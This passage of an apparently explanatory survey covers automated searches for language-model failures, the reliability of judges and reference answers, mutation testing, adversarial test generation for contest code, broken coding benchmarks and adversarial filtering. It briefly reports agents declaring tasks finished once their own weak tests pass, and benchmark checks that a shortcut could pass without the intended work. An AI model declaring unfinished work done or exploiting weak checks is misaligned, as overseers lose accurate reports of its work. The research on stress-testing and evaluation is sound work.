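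ProbeLLM stores the questions in two trees, one for each kind of step, where each new question branches off the one that prompted it. To decide where to add the next question, it gives each branch v below a point u the score

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N is the number of questions tried from a point, and E(v) is the number of questions tried from v that made the target fail. The first term favours branches with a high failure rate, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between them.

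Suppose β is 0.5 and the search has tried 20 questions from u. Branch A has produced 6 failures in 10 questions, so its score is 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87. Branch B has produced 1 failure in 2 questions, so its score is 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11, and the search tries B next. If the target answers that question correctly, B's score falls to 0.84 and the search returns to A. The search uses the same formula to choose between Macro and Micro steps.

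The proposer can search the web and run Python code to write questions and work out the reference answers. ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer, so the judge compares two answers instead of deciding from its own knowledge what is true.

### From single failures to failure modes

A developer can't tell what to repair from a list of 200 wrong answers. ProbeLLM tries to group failures by how the model went wrong. If a model overlooks a "not" in one history question and recalls the wrong date in another, grouping by topic would put two different errors together. GPT-5.2 therefore writes a short description of each error. A clustering program then compares the questions and descriptions to find dense groups of similar failures, and leaves out isolated ones.

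Finally, a language model describes what each group has in common. Its input is a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with a similar question that the target answered correctly. These pairs are meant to prevent overly broad descriptions, because a target that fails on one kind of percentage problem may be good at percentages in general.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier, using GPT-5.2 as both proposer and judge. They took starting questions from five benchmarks and allowed 100 new questions per benchmark. The new questions cost less than ten cents each on average. Averaged over the benchmarks, the share of wrong answers ranged from 37% for GPT-oss-20b to 80% for Llama 3.1 8B.

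The researchers also compared ProbeLLM's failures with those from the original benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the clustering program sorted about 240 benchmark failures into 4 groups and about 240 ProbeLLM failures into 19. When the researchers clustered an equal mix of the two, few groups contained failures from both sources. ProbeLLM's failures were clearly more varied, but some of that variety may be in the topics, since Macro steps change the topic on purpose and the clustering program's input still includes the question.

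Huang, Jiang and colleagues then compared ProbeLLM with two older methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The model got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, depending on the benchmark, versus 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier search for weaknesses, and 35% to 46% for PAIR. The researchers call PAIR a reference point rather than a strict competitor, because its designers had a different goal. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the tree search, because the older methods also used different rules for scoring answers and generating questions. A better baseline would use the same proposer and tools to write questions without feedback.

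### Does the feedback help?

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues ran this kind of comparison at Microsoft in *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), testing meeting assistants, which answer questions about the transcript of a meeting. A planner model chooses which skills to test, such as remembering who said what or putting events in order. It receives the results so far but never the transcript. A second model reads the transcript and writes questions that a participant might ask. The judge receives only the transcript, the question and the answer, with no information about the weakness the planner suspected. It scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure.

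The researchers compared six versions of the search on five transcripts, with three runs per transcript. Each run had 20 rounds of up to ten questions.

| Version | Failure rate | Tokens per failure (millions) | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 7.1% | 2.14 | 34.5 |
| Skills chosen at random | 2.9% | 5.27 | 14.6 |
| No record of which skills were tested | 6.2% | 2.27 | 33.1 |
| Judge scores faithfulness only | 5.2% | 3.86 | 34.1 |
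| All questions written at once | 4.5% | 3.93 | 6.1 |
| One question per round | 6.5% | 3.05 | 153.3 |

The full search found about 2.5 times as many failures per question as a version that chose skills at random. The two did equally well in the first round, but by round 15 the full search found 3.5 times as many, as one would expect if the planner was learning from the results.

The full search has a smaller advantage over a stronger baseline. When the model wrote all its questions at once, without feedback, the failure rate was 4.5%, and the full search's rate was only 1.6 times as high. The full search was also much slower. If each version asked the same number of questions, the full search found no more failures per minute than random choice, while writing all the questions at once found more than three times as many. But the failures found by writing everything at once were milder, and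 each took almost twice as many tokens to find. The full search is therefore the better choice when computing costs matter more than time.

Removing the record of tested skills, which used a formula similar to ProbeLLM's, made no statistically significant difference. The planner still had access to past results, which seems to have been enough. This is a reason to doubt that ProbeLLM's formula contributes much, though the two systems use their formulas differently.

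Other studies also found smaller gains over good baselines. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) reports 126 failures for a specially trained questioner and 109 for an untrained one, although the trained versions also tested 11 skills that no baseline explored. *Where World Models Break* (2026) covers models that predict how an environment will change. With 64 attempts per run, random search found a failure that met a severity threshold in 10.9% of runs, a standard adaptive method in 40.6% and the paper's new adaptive method in 54.7%. The difference between the two adaptive methods was not statistically significant at that threshold (p = 0.061), but it was when averaged over 16 thresholds.

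### Is the model wrong, or the test?

Every failure in these searches depends on a machine-written question and usually on machine grading. Five human reviewers checked a sample from ProbeLLM and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If the sample is representative, about 6 in 100 questions have a wrong reference answer, and the judge will mark correct answers to them as failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 36% of the questions derived from the MMLU benchmark, so up to 18% of those failures could be false. As with an imperfect judge, the share could be higher for a stronger model.

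Automated search can compound errors in the reference answers. The program will treat a question with a wrong reference answer as a promising place to find more failures and request similar questions, which may repeat the mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists this kind of response to faulty scores as a class of error separate from faults in the judge, the scoring software and the labels.

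Faulty questions may have inflated the failure rates in one of ProbeLLM's results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% wrong and GPT-5.2 got 32% wrong. When Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, wrote them, the rates rose to 56% and 46%. Huang, Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works with different models writing the questions. But a weaker model probably also writes more faulty questions, which would raise the failure rates too.

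People don't always agree on which questions are faulty. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), two experts checked 150 machine-written multiple-choice questions about British public health advice. They agreed on 81%, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Better instructions and a newer model seemed to improve the questions. An automatic check rejected 44% of a sample from an early version and about 8% from the final one.

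The judge can be wrong more often than the reference answers. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 120 questions about a program and found that 119 of the reference answers were correct, but only 93 of the judge's first 120 verdicts were. ProbeLLM's reviewers, by contrast, agreed with its judge every time.

For the meeting assistants, Khairy and colleagues tested their judge on 90 answers, using ratings from another company's model as the standard. When the judge marked an answer as a failure, it was right 85% of the time, and it caught 81% of the failures. But two thirds of those answers were deliberately weak or altered to contain faults. In the search itself, the judge marked only about 7% of answers as failures, so false alarms probably made up a larger share of the reported failures than in the test.

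*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes false alarms at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company's judges reported 140,000 failures, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. On a separate set of 2,482 test cases, only 24 of 4,002 reports were correct. The team then rewrote the judging instructions to require clear failures, chose the best judge for each kind of fault, and often required several runs of the same judge to agree. This left 88 reports, of which 43 were correct. Reducing false alarms therefore need not mean finding fewer real failures, though about half of the remaining reports were still wrong.

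### Testing agents in working environments

An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, for example by editing files and running programs. Testing one requires a working environment as well as a question. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends ProbeLLM's approach to such tasks. A model takes a benchmark task and builds a new version, with its own files, a reference solution and a program that checks the result. The program must accept the reference solution and reject an attempt that does nothing.

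Those two conditions are far from enough. In 1,451 rounds of building, they ruled out 349 versions. A separate model then read the remaining 1,102 and rejected 638. The most common fault was that a shortcut could pass the check without doing the intended work. Other checks tested the wrong outcome or imposed requirements that the instructions didn't mention.

Huang, Ma and colleagues still found faults in 6 of the 20 environments they inspected by hand. One had a wrong expected answer, and five had ambiguous formatting rules. Because the sample is small, the true share of faulty environments could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. They also rechecked nine environments because every agent had failed them. The reference solution still passed in all nine, so those tasks were at least possible.

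The researchers tested 22 combinations of 15 models and seven *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and actions. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Starting from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks, ProbeAgent built 347 environments and recorded 1,244 failures. Some agents planned an action but never carried it out. Others kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file.

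### Does the same mistake happen again?

An explanation of one failure is a guess about its cause. ProbeAgent tests the guess by building "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected cause but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but didn't save the report, a sibling task might be to query a database and save the result. If the agent doesn't save the result either, the explanation becomes more plausible.

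Most explanations did poorly. The researchers tested 119 of the 239, and 94 of those had at least the required three siblings. For 48 of the 94, the same mistake never recurred. It recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings for only 20, and less often for the other 26. A weakness may be real even if the mistake doesn't recur, because three siblings are a small sample and agents vary from run to run. But a developer who had tried to repair all 94 supposed weaknesses would probably have wasted much of the effort.

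A count of failure modes can also overstate how many recurring patterns a search found. ProbeAgent sorted its 1,244 failures into 565 groups and wrote an acceptable description for 536 of them. But 361 of the 565 groups (64%) contain a single failure, so they show no recurring pattern. Only 27 groups include failures from more than one combination of model and harness.

The counts also depend on the grouping method. On a set of 961 failures, ProbeAgent produced 505 groups with its usual check that members of a group are similar enough. Without that check, it produced 23, one of which contained 650 failures. Two people who reviewed 30 failures accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. The descriptions mostly fit the failures, but this doesn't show that the failures fall naturally into 505 groups or 23.

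Different labelling methods can produce different patterns from the same failures. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) sorted failed school-test questions by keyword, then had a model label 450 of them independently. The two sets of labels agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.27. The keyword labels showed three differences between question formats, but only one of them also appeared in the model's labels.

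Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, treat each proposed pattern in a model's behaviour as a hypothesis that needs fresh evidence. One such pattern might be that the model exceeds 100 words in more than 20% of its summaries of famous novels. They found that the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real, was between 40% and 95% for several existing search methods that use language models. The patterns cover behaviour in general, not only failures, but a search for failures can produce false patterns in the same way, by generalizing from a few examples.

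Their first remedy uses half the budget to find patterns and half to test them with new questions. The test gives each pattern an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when the pattern isn't real. Suppose a search proposes 20 patterns and the tester tolerates a false discovery rate of 10%. The tester can accept the k strongest patterns if each has an e-value of at least 20/(0.1 × k), or 200/k. A single pattern needs an e-value of 200, but five can pass together if each reaches 40. The remedy brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss because the number of patterns doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

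### What the search leaves out

Even a list of real failure modes can be narrow. In one part of the ProbeAgent study, five starting tasks produced about 94% of the groups. Eight categories cover almost all the failures of the meeting assistants, and three of them account for 60%: confident restatements of vague remarks, unsupported numbers or claims of completeness, and statements attributed to the wrong speaker. These may be common mistakes, but a search that rewards failure will return to whatever produced failures before, which could exaggerate their share.

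A search can also stop too early. Ribeiro and Lundberg ran AdaTest on one model until failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) reports that another method then quickly found about five more kinds of failure for each concept they had supposedly fixed.

Results can also be biased when the model being tested is related to the one that writes or scores the tests. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), models wrote translation tests and scored the results, and each model ranked itself first. Both the choice of test material and the scoring contributed to this bias. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models generally do better on benchmarks they generated themselves. According to *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

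In a search for failures, this bias would hide weaknesses that the proposer, judge and target share. Khairy and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write and judge the questions, and one of their targets was GPT-5.2-chat. That model failed on 5.2% of questions, compared with 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.2-chat is probably the best of the three, but the bias would also lower its measured failure rate. They checked the judge against another company's model, which reduces the risk of biased verdicts but can't reveal questions that the proposer never generated.

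Human testers might think of those questions. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) reports that people were five to ten times more effective at finding faults in language models with AdaTest than without it, but this doesn't show how people compare with automated search. Direct comparisons exist for ordinary software. *PROBE* (2026) compares bugs that coding agents found with those that human maintainers had fixed. Most of the agents' additional findings were real bugs, but the agents more often reported local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, while the humans' list had more cases of incomplete input handling and errors in public interfaces. The agents' findings also resembled each other's much more than they resembled the humans'. *Automated Soap Opera Testing Directed by LLMs and Scenario Knowledge* (2024) reports that automated and manual testing of apps such as Firefox found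 comparable numbers of bugs but had only two in common. If the same is true of language models, adding human testers would reveal more new kinds of failure than adding a second automated search.

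## How can you tell whether a set of tests is strong enough?

When a model reviewed ProbeAgent's new environments, the most common fault was a check that an agent could pass without doing the work. Benchmarks of AI-written code can have the same weakness. They usually count a program as correct if it passes every test in a fixed set, called a *test suite*, so a weak suite accepts some incorrect programs. To measure how weak a suite is, a tester can apply adversarial selection to it by running it on incorrect programs and counting how many it accepts.

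### Planting faults on purpose

In *program mutation* testing, the tester creates faulty versions of a working program. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as replacing > with <, and runs the test suite on the changed version, called a *mutant*. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected the mutant. Richard Lipton proposed the idea as a student in 1971. The tester wants changes that make the output wrong, whereas Orion, the compiler-testing tool, makes changes that should leave the output the same.

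Suppose a library charges $2 for each day a book is late, up to a maximum of $10:

```
1  function fee(days):
2      amount = 2 * days
3      if amount > 10:
4          amount = 10
5      return amount
```

The suite has three tests, for 0, 2 and 9 days. The correct fees are 0, 4 and 10.

| Mutant | Change | fee(0) | fee(2) | fee(9) | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Line 2: 2 + days | 2 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
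| B | Line 2: days * days | 0 | 4 | 10 | No |
| C | Line 3: amount < 10 | 10 | 10 | 18 | Yes |
| D | Line 3: amount >= 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 | No |
| E | Line 4: amount = 11 | 0 | 4 | 11 | Yes |

Mutant B survives because 2 × 2 and 2² are both 4. A fourth test, for 3 days, would detect it, since B returns 9 instead of 6. No test can detect mutant D, which differs from the original only when the amount is exactly 10 and then sets it to 10. Testers call D an *equivalent mutant* and leave it out of the count:

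mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The suite's *mutation score* is 3/(5 − 1), or 75%, and the fourth test would raise it to 100%. This score is a stricter measure than code coverage. The test for 9 days executes every line by itself but detects only C and E, so a suite with just that test would have full coverage and a mutation score of 50%.

Equivalent mutants are the main practical difficulty. No program can always decide whether two programs behave identically, so people have to inspect the surviving mutants, and there can be thousands of them in a large program. If the tester overlooks an equivalent mutant, the score is too low. In the example, counting D would limit even a perfect suite to 80%.

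The method also assumes that planted faults resemble real ones. Its supporters argue that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests that catch simple faults will catch most complicated ones too. This is less convincing for programming contests, where people often choose an approach that can't work. A single small change to a correct program is unlikely to produce that kind of mistake, so a suite could have a perfect mutation score and still accept programs that make it.

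### Hacks in programming contests

Contest sites have large collections of real wrong programs, including many that passed the official tests. *Codehacks*, by Hort and Moonen, describes an earlier study of 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems from the contest site AtCoder. Extra random tests exposed wrong solutions to 43.1% of the problems. The paper also describes EvalPlus, a 2023 framework for strengthening benchmarks of AI-written code. EvalPlus gives ChatGPT a solution and some sample inputs, asks for interesting new inputs, and mutates these to produce many more.

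On another contest site, Codeforces, contestants can try to *hack* a competitor's program that has passed the initial tests by submitting an input on which it fails. They gain points if the hack succeeds and lose points if it doesn't, so they have a reason to look for a specific fault instead of guessing.

Hort and Moonen counted 1,002,339 attempted hacks, of which 393,382 (39%) succeeded, although their chart gives 42%. About 15% of the attempts used inputs that broke the problem's rules, so it is evidently easy for contestants to write an invalid test.

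The Codehacks dataset contains 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems. Hort and Moonen had to leave out another 104,765 because Codeforces abbreviates long inputs. A hacker often needs a very long input to make a program exceed its time limit, so the dataset probably contains too few tests for slow programs. The dataset includes the source code of only 2,196 hacked programs, but testers can run the inputs on any new solution to the same problem.

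### Can language models find the breaking input?

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark built from Codeforces submissions. A language model receives a problem and a wrong program, and must write code that prints a valid input on which the program fails. A script checks the input against the problem's rules and compares the wrong program's output with a correct program's output.

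In their illustration, the problem is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. The wrong program always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram. It fails on a test with a 9 kg limit, one 7 kg item worth $8, and three 3 kg items worth $3 each. The program takes the $8 item and has no room for another, but the three lighter items would have fitted exactly and are together worth $9.

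REFUTE contains 324 wrong programs from contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. Sinha and colleagues prioritised programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before being hacked. They removed 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute, and another 21 whose authors had deliberately planted faults for others to hack.

In early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found inputs that made about 9% of the incorrect programs fail, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve about 49% of the problems. Giving it a correct program for comparison barely helped. Sinha and colleagues conclude that finding a fault can be harder for a model than solving the problem. However, the 49% is an estimate, and removing the programs that were easiest to break must have lowered the 9%. DeepSeek-V3 broke 15% when it wrote a generator of random inputs and could use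 a correct program to check them.

More recent models do much better on a related task. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had models attack wrong programs that had passed a benchmark's tests. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of them, GPT-5-Mini 51% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 36%. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek V3.2 broke only 24%. These results aren't directly comparable with REFUTE's, because the programs were different and the models worked within a system built for the task. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) sets a task closer to REFUTE's, allowing one input per faulty program.

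Even coding agents still struggle to judge whether a program is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) tested ten agents on requests to change real open-source projects. When asked whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. They also tended to declare a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% when each request built on the code from the one before.

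### How CodeHacker strengthens a suite

CodeHacker's targets come from CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems with tests and submitted programs. Shi and colleagues picked about 6,000 cases in which the collection's tests accepted a program that Codeforces had rejected. An attack succeeds if the new input obeys the problem's rules, a reference solution handles it correctly, and the target program fails. The model writes only the input, and the reference solution produces the expected output, so the model can't introduce a wrong answer.

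Before attacking any programs, the system looks for faults in its own tools, including a *validator*, which decides whether an input obeys the rules. A language model tries to write an illegal input that the validator accepts and a legal but unusual one that it rejects. If either attempt succeeds, the model rewrites the validator. The process stops after a set number of failed attempts in a row.

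The other tool is a *checker*, which decides whether an output is correct. The model tests it with wrong outputs that look right and correct outputs that look unusual. The model may be mistaken about which outputs are correct, so it uses very small inputs and explains its reasoning for a second model to review. Human experts had to repair the tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for difficult problems.

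Shi and colleagues give examples of faulty validators in CodeContests+. In one problem, the validator rejected memory blocks of size 1, which the problem allows, so no test could include them. In another, about a network of 2,000 people, the validator allowed almost two million friendships, although the limit is 100,000. A correct program written for that limit could run out of time on such an input, and the suite would wrongly reject it.

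In the attack itself, a model reads the target program, runs it on small inputs to test suspected faults, and calculates whether it could run out of time or produce numbers too large to store. CodeHacker then has three strategies:

- *Stress tests* use the largest permitted inputs or extreme structures, such as a network in which everyone is connected to everyone else.
- *Targeted tests* exploit the particular fault that the model suspects. For large inputs, the model writes a program to generate them.
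- *Anti-hash tests* break programs that compare long texts by a short numerical fingerprint, or *hash*. If two different texts have the same hash, the program treats them as identical.

If there are M possible hashes, about 1.18√M random texts give an even chance that two of them have the same hash. For four billion possible hashes, that is only about 75,000 texts. Only about 0.4% of the target programs were vulnerable to an attack using matching hashes, but the attack broke all of those programs.

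The other parts of the system made modest contributions. With GPT-5-Mini, the full system broke 51.4% of the targets. The rate fell to 46.6% when the model couldn't revise unsuccessful inputs, and to 49.9% without the initial analysis of the program. That 1.5-point difference is small, though Shi and colleagues call the analysis vital. Experts inspected 600 of the successful inputs and found them all valid.

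On 1,000 problems with a single correct output, the new tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 85.7% to 96.3%. On another 1,000 problems with more complicated judging rules, the share rose from 84.0% to 96.1%. The measurement seems to include the programs that the new tests were designed to break, so the improvement on other wrong programs may be smaller.

The stronger tests lowered the scores of five model configurations by between 1.7 and 3.5 points. Gemini 3.0 Flash went from leading GPT-5-Mini by 0.2 points to trailing it by 0.2. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5-Mini is more robust, but both gaps are too small to support a ranking.

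They also used the tests for training. A small model, Qwen3-4B, practised on contest problems and received a reward only when its program passed every test. The researchers then gave it 287 problems from AtCoder, a different site from the one that supplied the training problems. Their percentages correspond to 122 problems solved at the first attempt before training, 126 after training with the old tests and 134 with the new ones. The improvement is encouraging, but eight extra problems could easily be due to chance or to differences between training runs. *Solvita* (2026) describes a system that attacks its own solutions in a similar way while still working on a problem.

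### Tests that reject correct solutions

A suite can also be too strict. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report or feature request from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on the model's code. The model doesn't see these tests, which the developers wrote to check one specific change. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a filtered version, SWE-bench Verified, partly because the original tests were often too specific. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

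That review missed many faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the developers' own solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

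In one problem, the model must add type information to the diagrams of code that a program draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model that solves the problem correctly but gives the function another name will fail. In another case, the developers had fixed three faults in one function of SymPy, the algebra system. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

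The 59.4% applies only to problems selected because a model had trouble with them. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the 362 problems that weren't selected. An audit of failures also couldn't show how often the tests had accepted a wrong solution.

Tests that require details missing from the problem description also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from a later version of the software. On such a problem, a pass may be evidence that the model saw the answer in training, and a failure is weak evidence about its ability to program.

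OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This audit also found weak tests. The engineers named incomplete testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the first review.

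The best models had already reached 80.3% on those tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, at least ten points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some of those passes may have been incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, and others may have depended on memory or a lucky guess. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the scores without the broken ones.

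Overly strict tests can change scores without changing which model comes first. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a tool that searches tests for names and file paths that an agent could not have inferred from the task. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of 98 tasks had at least one such test. Parts of tasks with these tests failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without them. Removing the tests changed scores but left the overall ranking much the same. Ding also checked four other benchmarks and found such tests in a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, but in almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

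ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, has a similar difficulty. An agent can run a program but not read its code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that the hidden tests can cover obscure behaviour that the agent cannot discover. An agent solves a task only by passing every test, so a single unfair test makes the task impossible.

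Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a competing version of the benchmark, reports that each original test had to pass on the real program and fail on a dummy. In terms of program mutation, the dummy is a single mutant that is extremely easy to detect. As with ProbeAgent's environments, a test can meet both conditions and still be faulty.

### Why harder tests can make a suite worse

A suite therefore has two error rates. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong programs that pass, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct programs that fail. The mutation score reflects only false acceptances, so a suite that rejected every program would have a perfect score.

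When a program has to pass every test, adding a test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. More tests can therefore lower the false acceptance rate, but they can also raise the false rejection rate. If a tester adds 100 tests that each have an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting a given correct program, the new tests will reject 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of correct programs.

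Harder tests carry more of this risk. A tester looking for unusual inputs works close to the limits of what the problem allows, where it is easy to break a rule or run into an ambiguity in the description. A very large input can also make a correct program exceed the time limit on a slightly slower computer.

Shi and colleagues measured both rates for five suites, including the original CodeContests, their strengthened version of it (CodeContests++), HardTests, and TACO. The table covers the 1,000 problems with a single correct output.

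| Suite | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| CodeContests++ | 3.7% | 4.1% |

From each row to the next, false acceptances fall and false rejections rise. CodeHacker's tests, which account for the difference between the last two rows, greatly reduced false acceptances and only slightly increased false rejections. Shi and colleagues had already removed invalid inputs from all five suites, which probably helped. The removal also exposed a weakness in CodeContests+. On the problems with more complicated judging, the suite then rejected a slightly smaller share of wrong programs, because some of them had failed only on invalid inputs.

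They argue that the extra rejections in the last row are justified because programs previously thought correct have hidden faults. That is possible, since even official tests miss faults. But the percentages don't show whether a rejection comes from a newly discovered fault or an unfair test, so someone has to examine the rejected programs individually.

As with an imperfect judge, false rejections matter more when the system under test is strong. If a share p of a model's programs is correct, and the suite has a false acceptance rate a and a false rejection rate r, the model's expected score is:

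score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the rates in the table give an expected score of 83.9% on CodeContests and 77.4% on CodeContests++, so the stronger suite, CodeContests++, is closer to the true rate. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the expected scores are 97.5% and 94.0%, so the weaker suite is closer, and about two thirds of the programs that CodeContests++ rejected would be correct. These estimates assume that the model's programs resemble the contestants' programs used to measure the rates.

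Even a suite with no errors of either kind measures only what its tests check. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) looked at agents' work on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The code often did what the task required, but the projects couldn't easily use it as it was because of poor formatting, missing tests or poor overall quality.

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that no finite set of tests can separate correct code from code that merely looks correct, and that benchmarks should require proofs. A proof covers every input, so it would eliminate false acceptances if the statement to be proved were correct. But someone has to write that statement, and an omission in it lets a wrong program through just as a missing test does. CompCert, the mostly proved compiler, had such an omission in its description of the processor.

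## How are AI benchmarks built from questions that models get wrong?

Some benchmark builders test each candidate question on AI models and use the models' mistakes to decide which questions to keep. A model used this way is called an *adversary model*. The coding benchmarks in the last section, by contrast, take their problems from contests and open-source projects, whether or not models find them hard. The first builders to use adversary models mostly wanted to remove questions that a program could answer from clues in the wording. More recent builders want questions that leading models can't yet answer reliably, because those models score above 90% on many older exams.

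### Removing questions that weak classifiers can guess

People who write multiple-choice questions often make the right and wrong answers look different without noticing. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) looked for such clues in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. The classifier never saw the questions, yet it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these differences are hard to avoid, because the truth about a misconception is often a denial. The difference is more obvious in HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting invented answers, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3.

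*Adversarial filtering* removes the items that an adversary model gets right. In AFLite, a well-known version, the adversary is a large group of weak classifiers. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it for WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which of two things a sentence refers to. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for example, the association between lions and predators gives away who "they" are. AFLite works like this:

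1. Use a language model to convert every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier on a random part of the items, then let it predict the answers to the rest.
3. Repeat step 2 many times with different random parts, so that each item collects many predictions.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, provided they exceed a threshold.
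6. Return to step 2 with the remaining items, and stop when few of them exceed the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and an item with two possible answers receives 40 predictions. If 36 are correct, its score is 0.9 and AFLite can remove it. If 21 are correct, its score is about 0.53, close to what guessing would give, so AFLite keeps it.

The lists of numbers have no readable meaning, so a builder can't easily tell which clue gave an item away. Namjoo and colleagues' method uses their six features instead. It removes the pair of answers that contributes most to the overall difference between true and false answers, retrains the classifier and repeats. This left 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs. The classifier's chance of scoring a random true answer above a random false one fell from 71.5% to 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Other clues may remain, since the method only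 removes the kinds it measures.

### Writing questions until the model errs

Filtering can only discard existing questions. In *model-in-the-loop* writing, people write new ones while an adversary model answers them. Researchers at the University of North Carolina and Facebook used this method to build Adversarial NLI, published in 2020. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither.

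The writer receives a text and one of the three labels. Suppose the text is "The museum opened in 1952 and moved to its present building in 1980", and the label is "contradicts". The writer might begin with "The museum has never moved". If the model correctly answers "contradicts", the writer tries something less direct, such as "Visitors in 1970 saw the collection in its present building". If the model now answers "follows", the writer seems to have found an error. Other people then label the sentence without seeing the writer's label, because the mistake may be the writer's.

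The researchers did this in three rounds. After the first, they used a stronger adversary model, and they trained the later models on data from earlier rounds. Facebook's Dynabench platform, launched in 2020, put the same procedure on a website for several tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection. Its designers wanted benchmarks that people could keep updating as models improved.

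Some evidence suggests that writing questions against an adversary model produces fewer giveaway clues. Namjoo and colleagues applied their six-feature classifier to several older language benchmarks and found weaker clues in Adversarial NLI than in SNLI and MultiNLI, two inference benchmarks that people wrote without an adversary model. The three benchmarks also use different texts, so the writing method may not explain the whole difference.

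### Humanity's Last Exam

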